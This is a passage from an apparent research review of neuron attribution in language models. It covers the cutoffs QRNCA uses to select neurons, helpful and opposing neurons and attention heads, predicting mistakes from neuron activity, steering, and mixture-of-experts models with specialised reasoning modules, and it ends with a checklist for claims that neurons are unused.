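QRNCA can also miss a step that depends on many weak neurons, because it discards any neuron that scores below 20% of the highest score. Suppose the strongest arithmetic neuron scores 0.02, which puts the cutoff at 0.004. If 500 commonsense neurons score 0.001 each, QRNCA discards all of them, even though their scores add up to 25 times that of the strongest arithmetic neuron.

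### Neurons that work against the answer

A model could also fail because some neurons make a wrong answer more likely. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a method called NeuronLLM to look for helpful and opposing neurons. They made three versions of each multiple-choice question, with the options in different orders, and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the correct option relative to the three others.

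The researchers used only five questions per task to find neurons and 100 others, each in three versions, to test them. To improve performance, they doubled the activations of helpful neurons and set opposing ones to zero. To harm it, they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons in total, and also tested 100 helpful neurons from an adapted version of QRNCA. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, in per cent:

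| Model | Attempt to harm, NeuronLLM | Attempt to harm, QRNCA | Attempt to improve, NeuronLLM | Attempt to improve, QRNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −50.3 | Accuracy rose | +8.9 | +2.4 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −56.7 | −18.9 | +10.0 | Accuracy fell |
| Llama 2 13B | −33.8 | −5.1 | +8.1 | +3.0 |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 8.9% would take a model from 50% to about 54.5%. In Llama 2 7B, silencing the neurons that QRNCA had selected for commonsense made the model slightly better at commonsense questions, so it did not need them. AgentCoMa used newer models and probably a separate set of neurons for each question, so its commonsense neurons may matter more. But given the QRNCA result, researchers should test whether a model needs such neurons before they treat their inactivity as a cause of failure.

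Silencing the opposing neurons alone raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 10.8%, averaged over CommonsenseQA and three language tasks. Doubling the helpful neurons raised it by 14.3%, and doing both raised it by 16.7%. The last figure is probably too high, because Li and colleagues reported the best of several mixtures for the combination. They also found that the same neuron can help with one task and hinder another.

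Attention heads can oppose each other as well. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied the heads that three Pythia models use to follow a rule from examples in the prompt. Some heads supported the right answer and others worked against it, and removing the opposing heads improved accuracy in all six settings. Large contributions of opposite sign can largely cancel, so a group of components with little overall effect may still contain some with large individual effects.

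In the garage question, opposing neurons might favour adding every number in the text. The commonsense neurons could then identify the right tools, but the model would still answer 18 because the opposing neurons had a stronger effect on the answer. Silencing the opposing neurons would correct the answer without changing the commonsense neurons. This could explain a wrong answer, but it would not by itself explain why the commonsense neurons are missing from the map.

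### Can neuron activity predict mistakes?

If a model tends to fail when certain neurons are inactive, their activity could warn users about unreliable answers. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with QRNCA. They pooled the neurons for each school subject and used only the activity of those neurons to predict the correct option on new questions. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions and of the model's own answers:

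| Subject | Neuron-based prediction | The model's own answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Chemistry | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Geography | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

These neurons clearly carry much of the information behind the model's choice. But the predictions can be about as accurate as the model without revealing its mistakes. They would add nothing if they always matched the model's answers. The predictions and the model are each wrong on 11% of the geography questions, so they could disagree on as many as 22%. It would be useful to know how often the model is wrong when they disagree.

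As a harder test, researchers could record the activity of the commonsense neurons on AgentCoMa's compound questions and check whether it predicts which questions the model answers correctly. These predictions would need to be more accurate than those from a simpler measure, such as the probability the model gives to its own answer.

### Steering neurons and training separate modules

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without retraining it. The gains on CommonsenseQA show that steering can modestly improve commonsense reasoning, and Christ and colleagues improved performance on mathematical word problems by slightly strengthening certain weights. Each result covers only one kind of question, so neither shows whether steering would help a model combine the two. In Llama-2-7B, doubling the activations of the neurons that QRNCA selected changed the answers to 12.6% of school-subject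 questions, but this figure includes changes from right to wrong, so it does not show that steering improved accuracy.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. "Inactive" has an exact meaning here, since an expert does no computation for tokens it does not receive. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the router missed better combinations of experts on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. Retraining only the last layer's router changed results on competition mathematics in two models.

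Steering the experts has so far shortened models' output more clearly than it has improved their accuracy. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports that steering shortened the text of four reasoning models by a median of 30%, while accuracy fell by at most half a point. Having experts does not by itself solve the problem in AgentCoMa. Of the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues discuss in detail, the two mixture-of-experts models had gaps of about 25 points, close to the average of 29.

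Ordinary experts need not correspond to kinds of reasoning. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, trained models in which they should. They copied each layer of a pretrained model four times, to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one expert in every layer. Training had three stages:

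1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 examples with written reasoning. GPT-4o had assigned each sentence of the reasoning to one expert.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general instructions, without assigning sentences to experts.

The specialisation largely remained after the last stage. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Overall, the models matched or outperformed similar models without this specialisation.

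In principle, this design suits compound questions, because the router could send the sentence about electrical tools to the world expert and the addition to the logic expert as the model writes its answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and a broad set of reasoning tasks, but did not compare performance on whole questions with performance on their separate steps. Their results show that a small model can learn separate modules without losing accuracy, but do not show that the modules close a compositionality gap.

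Because the researchers know what they trained each expert to do, they can also use these models to test methods for locating abilities, which is rarely possible. The localizer for hard arithmetic correctly identified the logic expert, but the one for theory of mind was much less successful at finding the social expert. A method can therefore miss a specialised part of a model even when researchers put it there.

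### Before calling neurons "unused"

An attribution map on its own supports a narrow claim: the method did not select these neurons for these questions at this token. Researchers who want to say that a model did not use the neurons, or that this caused its mistakes, should also report:

- whether "unused" means inactive, not contributing or not needed, with the cutoff for selecting neurons and the overlap expected by chance;
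- whether ablating the neurons harms new questions of the type used to find them, and does so more than ablating random neurons;
- how often the neurons are missing when the model answers a compound question correctly;
- scores for every token and for attention heads, including negative scores, and for the model's wrong answer as well as the right one;
- what happens to compound questions after ablation at all tokens, with more than one replacement value and a test for backups;
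- whether transplanting activations from a successful sub-question corrects failed compound questions more often than the same transplant into random neurons.
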